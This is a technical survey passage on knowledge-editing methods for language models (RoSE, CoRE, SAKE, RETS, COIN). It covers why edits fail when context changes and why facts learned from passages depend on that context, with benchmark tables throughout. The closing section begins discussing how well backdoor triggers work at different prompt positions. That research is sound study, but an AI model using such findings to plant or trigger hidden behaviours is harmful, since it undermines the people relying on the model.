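Liu and colleagues designed RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing) to both enlarge the tolerance radius and reduce the output shift. It optimises the shared value on several phrasings of each relation, eight by default, and averages their gradients before combining the relations. It also replaces the covariance matrix in MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix.

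In Qwen2.5-7B, the identity matrix reduced the average shift from 26.1 to 17.4, below the original tolerance radius of 23.3. The varied prompts raised the radius to more than 27, and two phrasings worked nearly as well as ten. In Llama-3.1 8B, the identity matrix reduced the shift only from 2.6 to 2.2, still above the radius of 1.7, so the varied prompts had to close the remaining gap.

These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B on prompts written as instructions:

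| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.0% | 38.7% | 64.3% |
| MEMIT | 50.5% | 44.7% | 63.6% |
| MEMIT-Merge | 75.5% | 52.8% | 63.8% |
| RoSE | 86.7% | 63.8% | 63.3% |

Removing either part of RoSE lowered both efficacy and paraphrase success, so the improvement doesn't come from the extra prompts alone. But to use RoSE, an editor must supply all the new facts about a subject together. The overall score on Llama-3.1 also fell from 67.3% after 20 sequential edits to 59.2% after 40.

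### Is the covariance term needed?

Liu and colleagues argue that locate-then-edit methods don't need the covariance matrix, because different subjects have nearly perpendicular keys. The average cosine similarity between two subjects' keys was about 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1 8B. If so, an edit hardly affects other subjects even when the identity matrix replaces the covariance matrix, and dividing by the covariance only magnifies harmless differences in wording. RoSE's specificity was within half a point of MEMIT-Merge's, which supports this argument.

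Their mathematical proof that the covariance magnifies these differences doesn't work. It assumes that $K^{\top}C^{-1}\delta \approx 0$, where the columns of $K$ are the edited keys and $\delta$ is the change in the key. But the output shift can be written as

$$\Delta W\,\delta = R\,(I + K^{\top}C^{-1}K)^{-1}\,K^{\top}C^{-1}\delta,$$

where $R$ holds the output changes that the edit should make. If the last factor were zero, the whole shift would be zero too, and there would be nothing to magnify. The measured reductions in the shift don't depend on the proof, and the worked example above shows that covariance can have this effect.

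The covariance is useful because it limits an edit's effect on other keys. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that ROME's formula minimizes the variance of the extra output that an edit adds for ordinary keys, if those keys follow a normal distribution with covariance $C$. In the worked example, the mean squared retrieved fraction over such keys is 0.50 with $C$ and 0.98 with the identity matrix.

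Average similarities can also hide the subjects most at risk. Liu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16". After an edit that made Elon Musk responsible for releasing the iPhone 16, the model also gave a Musk-related answer about the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge with the covariance matrix in place, so the matrix doesn't always protect similar subjects.

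The standard covariance matrix may also be estimated from the wrong text. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual Wikipedia text with text generated by the model itself. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 10.9% when the covariance came from Wikipedia. They attribute the difference to Wikipedia text rarely using the directions needed for mathematics and code, so that edits can damage them. Guo and colleagues saw a smaller benefit in diffusion models. Estimating the covariance from partly masked text, which matches the model's normal input, improved paraphrase success by 2.6 points.

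The amount of text matters less, unless it is very small. MEMIT's developers used about 44 million tokens per layer, but Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* that less than 0.3% of that was enough. Results deteriorated with the bare minimum needed to invert the matrix. A poor estimate is a particular problem in rare directions, because the inverse magnifies errors there.

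These findings may be compatible because they come from very different workloads. RoSE's tests involved a few facts about each subject and measured specificity with questions about other facts. Kwon and colleagues applied up to 20,000 edits and found severe damage to mathematics and coding abilities, which such questions can't detect. For a few edits to one subject, the evidence favours the identity matrix. Whether it is also better for thousands of edits is unknown, because the comparison on Qwen3-8B was between two covariance matrices. Repeating that comparison with the identity matrix would show whether protecting every direction equally is enough to preserve mathematics and coding abilities.

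## How does nearby text bring back the old fact or set off the new one by mistake?

An edit can fail even when the prompt names the subject exactly as the editor did. Suppose someone edits a model to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon instead of Apple. The model completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon", but it may go back to "Apple" if a question about the iPhone comes first.

Earlier text can change the key at "Cook", so the model retrieves less of the edit. Attention can also carry information directly from the earlier text to the last token, and that information may favour "Apple" even when the model retrieves the whole edit.

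Huang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *See the Unseen*, tested the first possibility by comparing MLP activations at the last subject token across paraphrased prompts. Most coordinates barely changed. Small changes in rare directions can still remove much of an edit's effect, so this doesn't rule out a problem with the key. When the researchers added random noise to these activations while computing single MEMIT edits, to imitate unseen contexts, paraphrase success on zsRE rose from 50.6% to 72.2%. Efficacy, which measures success on the edit prompts themselves, also rose, from 66.7% to 80.3%, so some of the gain did not come from better handling of new contexts.

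### Sentences linked to the old object

CHED (Contextual Hop Editing Dataset) tests edits by placing short sentences on related topics before the test prompt. To build it for *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entities linked to the subject, old object and new object of each edit in CounterFact. For example, one edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and the linked entities include Magic Johnson for Jordan, FIBA (the international basketball federation) for basketball and football for soccer.

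From each set of linked words, the researchers took the ten rarest in the dataset and kept the five closest in meaning to the original entity. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of up to 20 words around each one. The sentence had to lead naturally into the editing prompt without naming the subject or either object, as in "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." A second group of sentences names the subject, the old object or the new object.

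These are the success rates on Llama-3 8B after 1,000 edits. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own editing method.

| Sentence before the prompt | No edit | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Contains a word linked to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Contains a word linked to the old object | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Contains a word linked to the new object | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |
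| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the old object | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names the new object | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The rare words make CHED a deliberately hard test. MEMIT's success was 72.7% with them, but 88.0% when the researchers instead used common words linked to the old object.

The scoring is also strict, since an edit passes only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new object and never mentions the old one. This catches real reversals, such as an output that says people in Colombia understand English and then says the official language is Spanish. But it would also fail "soccer, which he took up after basketball", an answer that accepts the edit. A sentence about basketball makes any later mention of basketball more likely, so the 46.4% doesn't mean the model gave the old answer in more than half the cases.

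Naming the new object in nearby text biases the model toward that object instead. The unedited model passed 40.1% of the tests that did this, presumably by repeating a word it had just read, so MEMIT's 93.6% pass rate is weak evidence that the edit itself worked.

### Is it the word, the sentence or the speaker?

A linked word placed before the prompt reduces edit success nearly as much alone as it does in a full sentence. MEMIT's success was 73.2% with only the word and 72.7% with the sentence.

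Park and colleagues also replaced the linked words with random ones, and whole sentences with random sentences. They ran each version as plain text and as a message from the user, with the editing prompt at the start of the model's reply. These are MEMIT's results for the old object, scored on only the first ten tokens of output:

| Text before the prompt | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
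| Sentence with a linked word | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Sentence with a random word | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

The linked word lowered the score by only 1.7 points more than a random word did in plain text, but by 11.3 points more in a user's message. The random sentence also scored lower as a user's message, so the chat format accounts for part of the drop.

Park and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users leads them to give too much weight to what users write. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the plain text they treated as the model's own words had no chat markers. A fairer comparison would put the sentence inside the model's reply and keep the chat markers.

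The measured success rate also depends on the length of the scoring window. With the same kind of sentence in plain text, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% over ten tokens and 72.7% over fifty. If the two runs were otherwise alike, at least half of the failures over fifty tokens came from outputs that gave the new object first and mentioned the old one later.

### What attention weights can and can't prove

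Park and colleagues tested whether linked words draw the model's attention by measuring the last token's attention to each word of the sentence, averaged over all layers and heads. In unedited Llama-3 8B, the word linked to the old object received the most attention in 61.8% of sentences, compared with 40.6% for random words. They put chance at about 21%.

This shows that linked words attract attention, but not that the attention causes the failures. Words linked to the new object ranked first for attention even more often, in 67.1% of sentences, yet did the least harm. After editing, words linked to the old object ranked first in 59.1% of sentences with MEMIT and 57.8% with CoRE, a difference of 1.3 points, while the two methods' success rates differed by ten points.

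Among the five editing methods compared this way on Llama-3, the ones with lower attention to old-object words had higher success after those sentences. But the methods rank in the same order without a preceding sentence, so the pattern may only reflect how strong their edits are.

An attention weight doesn't show what information a head moves, and averaging over all heads can hide the few that matter. Showing causation requires an intervention such as attention knockout.

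### Making an edit less sensitive to context

MEMIT's random prefixes start with common words such as "The" or "Because", so they seldom have anything to do with the fact. CoRE (Context Robust Editing) uses 15 sentences instead, five each for the subject, the old object and the new object. It also adds a penalty to the optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell} - h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2.$$

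Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the model's vector in layer $\ell$ when prefix $i$ comes first, $D$ is its length, $L$ is the number of layers included and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The optimisation inserts the same value after every prefix, but later layers add information from the prefix, so the vectors become different. After ordinary MEMIT edits, the subject's vectors differed more between contexts than before. The penalty favours a value that keeps the vectors close together.

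On Llama-3 8B, the new sentences alone raised success after old-object words from 72.7% to 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.1%. The penalty contributed more on Mistral-7B, where the sentences raised success from 71.0% to 74.2% and the penalty raised it to 79.8%. CoRE's specificity on Llama-3 was 34.8%, about the same as MEMIT's 34.7%, but both were well below the unedited model's 48.1%. The results for linked words are the most informative, because CoRE's optimisation uses sentences that name the subject and both objects.

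A method's edits can also withstand nearby text because the method has damaged the model. On Llama-3, EMMET's edits succeeded 90.5% of the time after words associated with the old object, but specificity was 14.7%, and the model's average score on five general tests fell from 49.9% to 7.4%.

### Related text and expressions of doubt

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added a Wikipedia profile of the subject to the prompt, with the old answer removed. On Llama-2 7B, this lowered MEMIT's success from 99.9% to 81.2% and ROME's from 99.9% to 55.7%. The old answer appeared in 14.5% of outputs with MEMIT and 26.3% with ROME, and the model can't simply have copied it from the profile.

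Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 play a user in 50 conversations with edited models, asking about related facts without revealing the new answer. In 38% of the conversations, the model returned to the old answer at some point. One edit changed the author of *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. When asked about Dawkins's profession, the model recalled that he is a biologist and then retracted its claim that he wrote the book.

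Success was much lower when the user openly disagreed. In one test prompt, the user says the model's answer contradicts what they know and asks it to think again. In another, the user gives the old answer and the prompt includes an apology in which the model agrees. Success over these prompts was 24.2% for MEMIT, 16.9% for ROME and 1.3% for IKE, the in-context method, which had scored 93.2% after the Wikipedia profiles. IKE relies on a statement in the prompt, and here a later part of the prompt contradicts that statement.

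Both doubting prompts push the model to change its answer, so a failure may be due more to the model's compliance than to a weak edit. The paper gives an example of an unedited model that keeps a true answer under pressure. Trying the same objections on many true facts would show how often an unedited model changes its answer.

Training on related text didn't solve this problem. Adding such text to ROME's random prefixes raised success after Wikipedia profiles from 55.6% to 71.8%, but lowered success after doubts from 16.9% to 13.5%. Asking the edited model to first extract the underlying question raised success after doubts to 75.5%, but lowered success on fill-in-the-blank prompts from 67.0% to 41.7%.

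Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, leave the weights alone and change the model's last-layer vector while it runs:

1. They write about 100 paraphrases of the fact and record the final token's vector for each.
2. They record a second set of vectors from prompts that make the unedited model give the new object.
3. They fit a linear map, $m(h) = Ah + b$, that gives the first set the mean and covariance of the second.
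4. If a later prompt is close enough to the paraphrases, the system applies the map before the model chooses its next word.

On 150 edits to Llama-2 7B, SAKE produced the new object in 92.0% of cases after the first kind of doubt and 98.7% after the second, compared with 1.3% and 23.3% for ROME. SAKE's map acts after all the attention layers have run, so none of them can undo the change at that token.

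The test prompts already contained the new object, which a model could repeat. ROME received the same prompts, so repetition can't easily explain SAKE's lead, but the possibility of repetition makes the scores harder to interpret. SAKE also had lower specificity than ROME on this model's ordinary CounterFact tests (85.6% versus 93.5%).

### How later attention layers restore the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" for edits that pass the usual tests but fail in certain contexts, where the model returns to the old answer. In one example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model gives the new answer, but goes back to the old one when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The researchers also tried repeating the old object (here, Joe Biden)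 and adding its Wikipedia summary.

When the Wikipedia summary preceded the prompt, Llama-3 8B gave the old answer in 55.0% of cases after ROME edits and 72.5% after AlphaEdit edits, although both methods had 100% efficacy. Because the researchers had selected test cases in which such reversals occurred, these percentages are useful for comparing methods but don't measure how common the problem is.

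To locate the cause, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the edited model with and without the prefix, then copied one vector at a time from the run with the prefix into the run without it. Copying vectors from early layers at the last subject token made the new answer less likely but didn't make the old one win. Copying vectors from later layers at the last token of the prompt did make the old answer win.

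They then converted these vectors into word probabilities. In about layers 5 to 15 of Llama-3 8B, the prefix made the new object less probable at the subject, but the new object still ranked above the old one. The prefix therefore seems to weaken the edit at the subject without bringing back the old fact there. Some later attention layers, including layer 27 after ROME edits, then raised the old object's probability at the last token, while the MLPs lowered it.

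Interventions support this account. When the researchers set the output of the suspect attention layers to zero in the prefixed run and repeated the copying, the old answer no longer overtook the new one. They also tried something narrower, removing only the heads whose output, read as word probabilities, gave the old answer more than 10%. These are the average probabilities on prefixed prompts before and after removing those heads:

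| Model | Editing method | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

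The heads clearly contribute, but the old answer remained ahead on average in every row, so other parts of the model must support it too.

Xie and colleagues went one step further and split each head's output into separate directions. If $W$ is the head's output matrix and $x$ its input, singular value decomposition gives

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}x)\,u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is a fixed direction and the number in front of it depends on the prompt. Removing the 10% of directions that most favoured the old answer lowered its probability from 61.4% to 48.6% in Llama-3 8B after ROME edits. The new answer's probability rose from 16.1% to 22.7%.

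They conclude that these directions encode the original knowledge. The heads may instead copy the old answer from the prompt, since all three kinds of prefix contain it. Repeating the interventions with CHED's linked words or Ma and colleagues' Wikipedia profiles, which leave out the old answer, would help separate copying from recall.

### When the new object appears in unrelated answers

An edit can also take effect where it shouldn't. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, call such edits "loud facts". After a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, mentioning the Louvre before "Obama was born in" led the model to answer "Rome". It also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican".

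ROME's edit takes effect at "Louvre", and later tokens can attend to the result even when the question is about Obama. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found attention heads that extract a subject's facts regardless of the relation the prompt asks about. These heads could then carry "Rome" to the answer.

Their benchmark, CounterFact+, tests for this error by putting a statement of the edited fact before each neighbouring prompt from Meng and colleagues. For example, it states that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then asks for Montesquieu's native language. The correct answer is still French.

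These are the shares of neighbouring prompts on which GPT-J preferred the right answer to the new object:

| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight change | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, probably because it tends to repeat a recently mentioned answer. A fair comparison therefore uses only the last column, where ROME scored 30 points below the unedited model and limited fine-tuning 9 points below. The extra sentence mentions both the edited subject and the new object, so these scores don't isolate the damage caused by the subject's name.

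Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured how far an edit changes the probabilities of all possible next words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)},$$

where $P$ is the unedited model's probability for word $w$ and $P^*$ is the edited model's. Both models receive the same prompt, so an effect that the extra sentence has on both alike mostly cancels out. This measure also detects a boost to a related word such as "Vatican". In GPT-J, adding the sentence made the divergence about 5 times larger for ROME and 11 times larger for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times larger for limited fine-tuning.

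### Tying an edit to its relation

An edit can also spread to other facts about the same subject, as Ye and colleagues found with MEMIT. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues describe a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL that changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. The edited model then named Shanghai Shenhua as Messi's club instead of FC Barcelona.

A test of such facts, added to CounterFact, checks whether the model still prefers the right answer to the new object. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL passed only 41.1% of the time. This result may understate the problem because the test compares only those two answers. In the Messi example, they are "FC Barcelona" and "Chinese", so a model that answers "Shanghai Shenhua" could still pass.

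The RETS editing method takes its key from the last token of the relation, which is also the last token of prompts such as "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of". The key can therefore depend on both the subject and the relation. RETS also edits a later layer, such as layer 36 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, where the vector at that token already contains information about the relation.

This creates a new risk, because other people's names followed by the same relation may produce similar keys. RETS therefore collects keys $K_p$ from prompts about other subjects and adds them to ROME's covariance term:

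$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\left((C + K_pK_p^{\top})^{-1}k_*\right)^{\top}.$$

The extra term reduces the edit's effect in directions that those prompts share. These are the results on CounterFact:

| Model | Method | Paraphrase success | Other subjects unchanged | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |
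| GPT-J | ROME | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | RETS | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | ROME | 93.4% | 77.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | RETS | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.1% |

RETS protects the subject's other facts much better, but its edits work on fewer paraphrases, as also happened when Deng and colleagues moved ROME's edit to the last token. Without the extra term, the score for other subjects in GPT-2 XL fell to 35.1%. Someone who wants to change only Messi's language has to choose between an edit that may also change his club and one that may fail when the prompt is reworded.

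## Does a fact learned from a passage need that passage to be recalled?

Recalling a fact learned from a passage depends to a large extent on recalling the passage. When an editor trains a model on a whole passage, the model recalls facts from the start much better than later ones. Putting the original text back in front of the question makes the later facts much easier to recall. Here the surrounding text affects the model during the edit, whereas the distracting sentences in CHED affect an edit when someone uses it.

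### Editing with a passage instead of a triple

A passage in the AKEW benchmark states that Marek Edelman spent much of his life working in London, and mentions his part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising and his work as a cardiologist. The passage has no marked subject, relation or object, and a user might ask about any of these facts. ROME and MEMIT don't fit the task of learning from such a passage well, because they need a subject at which to read the key and a specific object to write.

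UnKE, a method that Deng and colleagues designed for passages, trains a model to write out a whole passage in response to one question. It first finds a layer 7 vector for the question's last token that makes the model give this response. It then trains that layer to produce the vector while keeping the vectors for the question's other tokens unchanged.

A simpler approach is to fine-tune the model on the passage, which lowers its perplexity on that text. The model learns to predict each token from everything before it, so during training a fact in the fourth sentence always follows the first three. A later question won't include those sentences.

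### Recall falls along the passage

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, measured the effect in Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared three ways of training on AKEW's 975 passages: fine-tuning one MLP, LoRA (which trains small matrices added to frozen weights), and AdaLoRA (which also adjusts the size of those matrices). They then asked about the facts in the order they appeared.

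They scored the answers in two ways. BERTScore, as they computed it, is the cosine similarity between a vector for the model's answer and a vector for the correct one, both from a small sentence-embedding model. (The standard version compares the answers token by token.) ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $\ell$ words,

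$$\text{precision} = \frac{\ell}{\text{words in the model's answer}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\ell}{\text{words in the correct answer}},$$

and the F1 score is their harmonic mean.

BERTScore fell by up to 38.3% and ROUGE by up to 56.0% from the start of the passage to the end. The decline appeared with all three training methods, in both models, and for both questions and unfinished statements.

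These F1 scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one, not the share of answers that are correct. One passage says that the actress Blanchette Brunoy began her career in "the 1930s", and the fine-tuned Llama-3 answered "the 1990s". One of the two words matches, so this wrong answer has an F1 score of 50%. A correct answer followed by extra words can score lower.

### Putting the earlier text back

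Zhou and colleagues propose that the model ties each fact to the text that came before it in training, which they call context reliance. They tested this by measuring the probability of the correct answer with and without that text in the prompt, making sure that the text didn't contain the answer. For later facts, the probability dropped sharply when the text was missing but almost recovered when it was included.

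This suggests that the model stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. The earlier text doesn't contain the answer for the model to copy, and it couldn't help the model recall a fact that training had never stored.

However, the earlier text might also help a model guess what comes next. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, found that before any editing, Qwen2.5-7B predicted the later parts of passages better than the earlier parts, even with the sentences shuffled. Some of the recovered probability could therefore have been there without the edit. Zhou and colleagues compared the edited model only with itself. Giving the unedited model the same prompts would show how much of the recovery came from guessing.

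### Moving the same fact through the text

Each position in AKEW holds a different fact, so the later facts might also be harder. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, controlled for this by moving the first sentence of each Wikipedia article about a film to second, third, fourth or fifth place and training a new model for each arrangement. Recall of that sentence fell substantially when it came later, in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

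The models had memorised the articles almost perfectly, with a perplexity close to 1.00, the lowest possible value, when the preceding text was in place. When the researchers removed that text, the moved sentence became harder to predict, and its perplexity was higher the later it had appeared in the training text. Zhou and colleagues made the opposite change, restoring the context, and recall improved.

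*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) provides the best evidence against guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes in a fixed order. They drew each person's birth date, university and employer independently at random, so the earlier attributes gave no clue to the employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was 33% for the birth date, which always came first, and averaged 9.7% across all six attributes.

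To find where in a biography the model encoded the person's employer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the employer from the model's last layer at different points in the text. Its accuracy was only about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had learned something closer to "the person with this birth date, university and degree works at Meta" than to "Anya works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only her name.

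It is less clear whether the decline is worse in larger models. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found a steeper decline in the larger ones. In Saito and colleagues' tests on unaltered articles, exact-match accuracy fell from 40.9% for the first sentence to 10.7% for the sixth and later ones in the 7B model, and from 65.3% to 22.8% in the 70B model. The larger model lost more percentage points (42.5 against 30.2) but a smaller share of its initial accuracy (65% against 74%).

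### What one training step can do

Zhou and colleagues also prove that training can produce context reliance in a very simple model, with one attention layer and no MLP, after a single gradient step on a single example. Nearly all the attention goes to a relevant token and a context token, with the context token getting $\delta$ times as much as the relevant one. Each token already favours some old answers.

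The step strengthens the link between the new answer and the combination of the two tokens. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the scores afterwards are approximately:

| Tokens in the prompt | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and context | $\eta$ | $1/(1+\delta^2)$ |
| Relevant only | $\eta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ |

With $\delta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.8$, the new answer beats the old one by 0.80 to 0.50 when both tokens are present. Without the context token, the old answer wins by 0.71 to 0.57. The new answer's score falls because the shorter prompt matches only part of the stored combination and so retrieves 71% of the update, similar to the partial retrieval of a ROME edit. The old answer's score rises because the context token no longer dilutes it.

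The proof assumes that $\eta$ lies between $1/(1+\delta^2)$ and 1. Above 1, the new answer would win in both rows. The theorem therefore shows only that a gradient step can cause context reliance, whereas Zhou and colleagues call it "an inherent consequence" of gradient-based optimisation. Because the theorem covers only one context token, it also can't explain why recall gets worse along a passage.

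Results from training over many steps are mixed. Training Llama-3 for 30 steps instead of 10 didn't remove the decline. But when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even though each person still had only one biography in the fixed order. Questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, so it is far from a normal edit, but the result shows that gradient training can avoid most of the problem.

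### Do splitting and rewording help?

Zhou and colleagues tried to remedy this by training on each sentence separately. Recall improved slightly for later facts but dropped considerably for early ones, and it still declined along the passage. They suggest that splitting leaves words such as "he" and "it" with nothing to refer to. Replacing pronouns with names might help. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, repeating the full name in every sentence raised the classifier's early accuracy for the employer from about 2% to 55%.

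Training on several paraphrases of the passage lowered recall at every position. This conflicts with the other two studies, in which rewriting helped. The difference may be that rewording a passage doesn't necessarily change the order of its facts. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording and the order separately:

| Biographies of each person | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7% |
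| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

A single shuffled copy didn't help, presumably because the model still saw each fact after only one set of sentences. Saito and colleagues' results also suggest that order matters. Adding ChatGPT's rewrites of the film articles raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.1% on the first sentence, but only from 10.7% to 13.2% on the sixth and later sentences. ChatGPT had mostly kept the original order, despite being prompted to vary it.

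Zhou and colleagues' paraphrases may have had the same weakness. Their fine-tuning also ran for at most 25 steps, which may be too few for the model to benefit from varied text. Repeating the experiment with shuffled paraphrases and longer training would test both explanations.

Saito and colleagues had more success by replacing random input tokens during training while still asking the model to predict the original text. This makes the exact preceding words a less reliable cue. The 7B model's average accuracy rose from 14.9% to 30.4%, with gains at every position. Training was still far less effective than supplying the text. ChatGPT graded 90.6% of the 7B model's answers as correct when the article was in the prompt, compared with 50.8% for the best trained model without it.

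### Matching short contexts to long ones

COIN (Context-Independent editing), Zhou and colleagues' own method, trains the model to make the same prediction from a few recent tokens as from the whole preceding text. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,\Big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\Big).$$

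Here $k$ is the length of the short context, five tokens for instruction-tuned models. A second penalty discourages weight changes in directions that ordinary text often uses.

These are the ROUGE-L F1 scores for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Test | No edit | Fine-tuning | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | AKEW, unfinished statements | 17.6% | 51.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | AKEW, questions | 36.7% | 42.8% | 47.0% |
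| Llama-3 8B | UnKEBench | 17.5% | 36.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AKEW, unfinished statements | 15.5% | 45.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AKEW, questions | 34.2% | 43.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UnKEBench | 13.4% | 31.0% | 35.3% |

COIN scores 4 to 8.5 points higher than fine-tuning. The paper's headline figure of 23.6% is the relative gain on UnKEBench with Llama-3, where COIN scored 44.5% and fine-tuning 36.0%. UnKE scored only 17.1% there, slightly below the unedited model. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in existing editors, which can memorise a passage as a whole without giving reliable access to its individual facts.

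COIN also reduced the drop in ROUGE between the first and last positions from 41.8% to 22.9%. But not all of its overall gain comes from aligning contexts. On UnKEBench with Llama-3, the alignment penalty alone gave an F1 score of 39.2%, and the penalty on weight changes alone gave 40.7%.

The short context also carries a risk, because the last five tokens before "the 1930s" may be "began her acting career in", without Brunoy's name. Training the model to answer "the 1930s" from those words could change what it says about other actresses. Questions about the careers of people outside the passage would show whether this happens.

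### Are later facts learned less well?

Wu and colleagues tested the alignment penalty without COIN's other penalty and found much less benefit. They used UnFine, a benchmark from the *FABLE* paper with a separate question for each fact, whose order roughly follows the passage. These are the shares of key phrases that Llama-3.1 8B recovered in full on the first question and on the fifth:

| Part of UnFine | Fine-tuning | With alignment penalty | With focused views |
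|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 52.0% → 22.4% | 53.8% → 24.0% | 63.7% → 28.0% |
| CounterFact | 77.6% → 40.9% | 77.0% → 43.7% | 82.2% → 48.3% |
| MQuAKE | 68.6% → 45.1% | 68.8% → 44.4% | 76.0% → 49.0% |

The alignment penalty barely changed the decline. This isn't a full replication of COIN, because Wu and colleagues also edited a much earlier layer and applied the penalty to at most 12 tokens per passage. Recall was lower on the fifth question than on the first for all five editing methods, on both models and all three parts of the benchmark.

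Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker learning during the edit. The training signal for a token is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives it. If the earlier text raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.6, $1-p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and training does less to store the fact. On this account, some later facts are hard to recall because the edit stored them weakly, and restoring the earlier text helps partly because that text made them easier to guess even before the edit.

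Weak storage and reliance on context could both make a model fail to recall a fact without its passage. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the models memorised the biographies almost perfectly and couldn't have used the earlier attributes to guess the later ones, so weak storage can't be the main cause there. Nobody has yet separated the two causes in edits with natural passages.

Wu and colleagues' remedy, focused views, makes the earlier text a less reliable cue by changing its apparent position. While the model trains on one sentence, they shift the rotary position of each earlier sentence by a random number of tokens, then remove the shifts after the edit. For fine-tuning, the shifts had a standard deviation of one token. On part of the benchmark, these shifts raised Qwen2.5-7B's ROUGE-L recall on single facts from 20.8% to 25.1%, while the same training without shifts reached 21.0%. Larger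 shifts made the model worse at reproducing the passage. Across all the tests, later facts gained about as much as those in the middle of the passage, so recall still declined with position.

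## Does a backdoor trigger work anywhere in the prompt?

A backdoor trigger can be less effective in some parts of the prompt than in others, and the effect of position varies between models and tasks. In one small model, a trigger worked on 99% of inputs when placed at the end of the text, but on only 35% when placed at random positions inside it. In some larger models, triggers have worked about equally well at the start, in the middle and at the end.

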